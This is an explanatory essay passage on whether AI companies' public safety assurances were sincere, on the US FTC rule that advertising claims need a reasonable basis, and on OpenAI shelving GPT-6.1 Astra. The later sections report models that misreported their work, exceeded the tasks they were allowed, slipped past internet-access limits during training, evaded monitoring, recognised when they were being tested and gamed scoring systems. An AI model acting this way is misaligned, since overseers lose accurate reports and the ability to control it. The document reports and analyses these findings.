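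Evidence that a claim was **sincere but unchecked** would be a missing test and some sign that the speaker believed the claim. The clearest example is Sam Altman's announcement that the April 2025 update had improved GPT-4o's personality. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its best defence is that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, which is some evidence about personality. That defence would weaken if records showed that Altman knew what the Model Behavior team had said. Microsoft's first denial about India may be another example, because the company withdrew it after "more research".

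A statement may have been made by someone who had not heard about the warning. The best evidence of this would be support tickets and distribution lists that show where a complaint stopped. Mikhail Parakhin's statement that testing of Bing had produced "literally zero" negative feedback of this type is probably an example. In Parakhin's defence, Gupta had posted on a general forum where the representative didn't recognise the product. But his claim was a strong one, and he could have asked someone to search for complaints before making it.

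Google's assurance that it had released Bard with caution could also belong here, if the senior leaders never learned that two reviewers wanted to block the release. Google's best defence is Jen Gennai's account. She says she gave those leaders a longer list of risks and left out only an opinion that was outside the reviewers' role.

Proving that a speaker knew a statement was misleading takes a dated record showing that they had contrary information before making it and understood that information. None of the public assurances about these chatbots meets that standard. The strongest evidence of a knowing falsehood is Mira Murati's testimony that Altman told her something untrue about a safety review, but the alleged statement was made to a colleague rather than to the public, and the evidence depends on her recollection. The e-mails about monitoring prove that OpenAI executives knew of an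 objection, but proving an assurance insincere would also require a public statement in which one of them vouched for the monitoring.

The sincerity of Microsoft's October 2023 paper for the UK government is especially hard to judge. The paper described the joint review process without mentioning that the India test had skipped it. If its writers knew, they left out something their readers would have wanted to know. Microsoft's best defence is that its own spokesman apparently still didn't know eight months later. Dan Hendrycks's statement that xAI had tested Grok 4 can't be judged at all, because without a system card nobody could compare his statement with the tests.

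A speaker's ignorance does not excuse the company. If customer service, the review board and the product team each hold part of the information, the company can issue a false assurance without anyone lying. The company may even benefit, since a spokesman who doesn't know about a problem can sincerely deny it. Vaughan's account of NASA suggests that this can happen without anyone planning it. What a particular executive believed is therefore a poor test of whether the public was misled.

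### The American rule on advertising claims

Since a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, has held that an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The commission restated the rule in a 1984 policy statement. An advertiser without such a basis breaks the law even if it sincerely believed the claim. Evidence gathered later does not undo the violation, though the commission may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case.

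How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting proof and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that refers to tests must have tests that support the claim. Claims about health or safety usually need competent scientific evidence.

Under this rule, three of the four explanations for a failed assurance are not good excuses. The rule forbids unchecked claims. The company is responsible for its advertising even if its spokesman was uninformed. A narrow claim may also violate the rule, since the commission considers what a reasonable customer would take it to mean as well as its literal words. Knowledge can still affect the penalty, but the commission doesn't need to prove it to establish a violation.

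The commission has applied the rule to companies selling AI products. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. It also accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of lacking evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias, and Evolv of misleading schools about how well its AI scanners detected weapons. All three companies settled. None of the cases concerned an assurance that a chatbot was safe enough to release, so it is partly a guess how the rule would apply to one.

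It would probably work best on precise claims. If the commission questioned OpenAI's 0% figure for GPT-6 Astra, the company would have to produce the test results it had on launch day. "Most aligned model" would be harder to challenge, because the commission generally ignores puffery, which is praise too vague for a sensible customer to take as fact. Altman's remark about an improved personality might also count as puffery. An executive's policy essay or reply to critics on social media might not count as advertising.

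If xAI had told customers that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, the commission could have used the rule to demand the results and check their dates, which outsiders could not do. A system card published six weeks after launch would not have been enough by itself to support that claim.

Perversely, a company can avoid the rule by making no claims about safety, even implied ones, because it then has nothing to substantiate. Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 fill part of this gap by requiring a report whether or not the developer has made any promises.

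### A warning that OpenAI heeded

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, acting on a warning before any public failure. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. In internal tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do.

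Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Jain also said it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but Mint explains that OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

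This warning had most of what the testers' doubts in April 2025 lacked. It came from measurements, was about a specific behaviour, and reached people who could stop the release. OpenAI could also compare the results with an earlier model's, so it didn't have to choose between a tester's feeling and a good score.

However, the circumstances made the decision easier. The attack on Hugging Face had happened only two months earlier. On 20 September a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra got round the restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI then suspended much of its work with its most capable models. After that, releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been very hard to defend. The decision still came at a bad time for OpenAI, which announced it the day before its annual developer conference.

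Outsiders can't check whether the decision was right, because OpenAI did not name the two evaluations or say what results would have been good enough, and nobody can see how an unreleased model would have performed in public. Heeding a warning usually leaves this uncertainty. In the invented example, a company that stopped every launch with a specific warning would hold back 4.5 good launches for every 5 bad ones and never find out which were which. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused no trouble, the decision may one day look as excessive as the caution over GPT-2.

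OpenAI soon released a successor with a related fault. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading some forms of monitoring and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

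An outside test was more favourable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. But a model can complete its tasks honestly and still leave problems out of its reports. OpenAI's quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra reports its work more honestly than the model OpenAI held back, or whether in November the company accepted a fault that had helped to stop a release in September.
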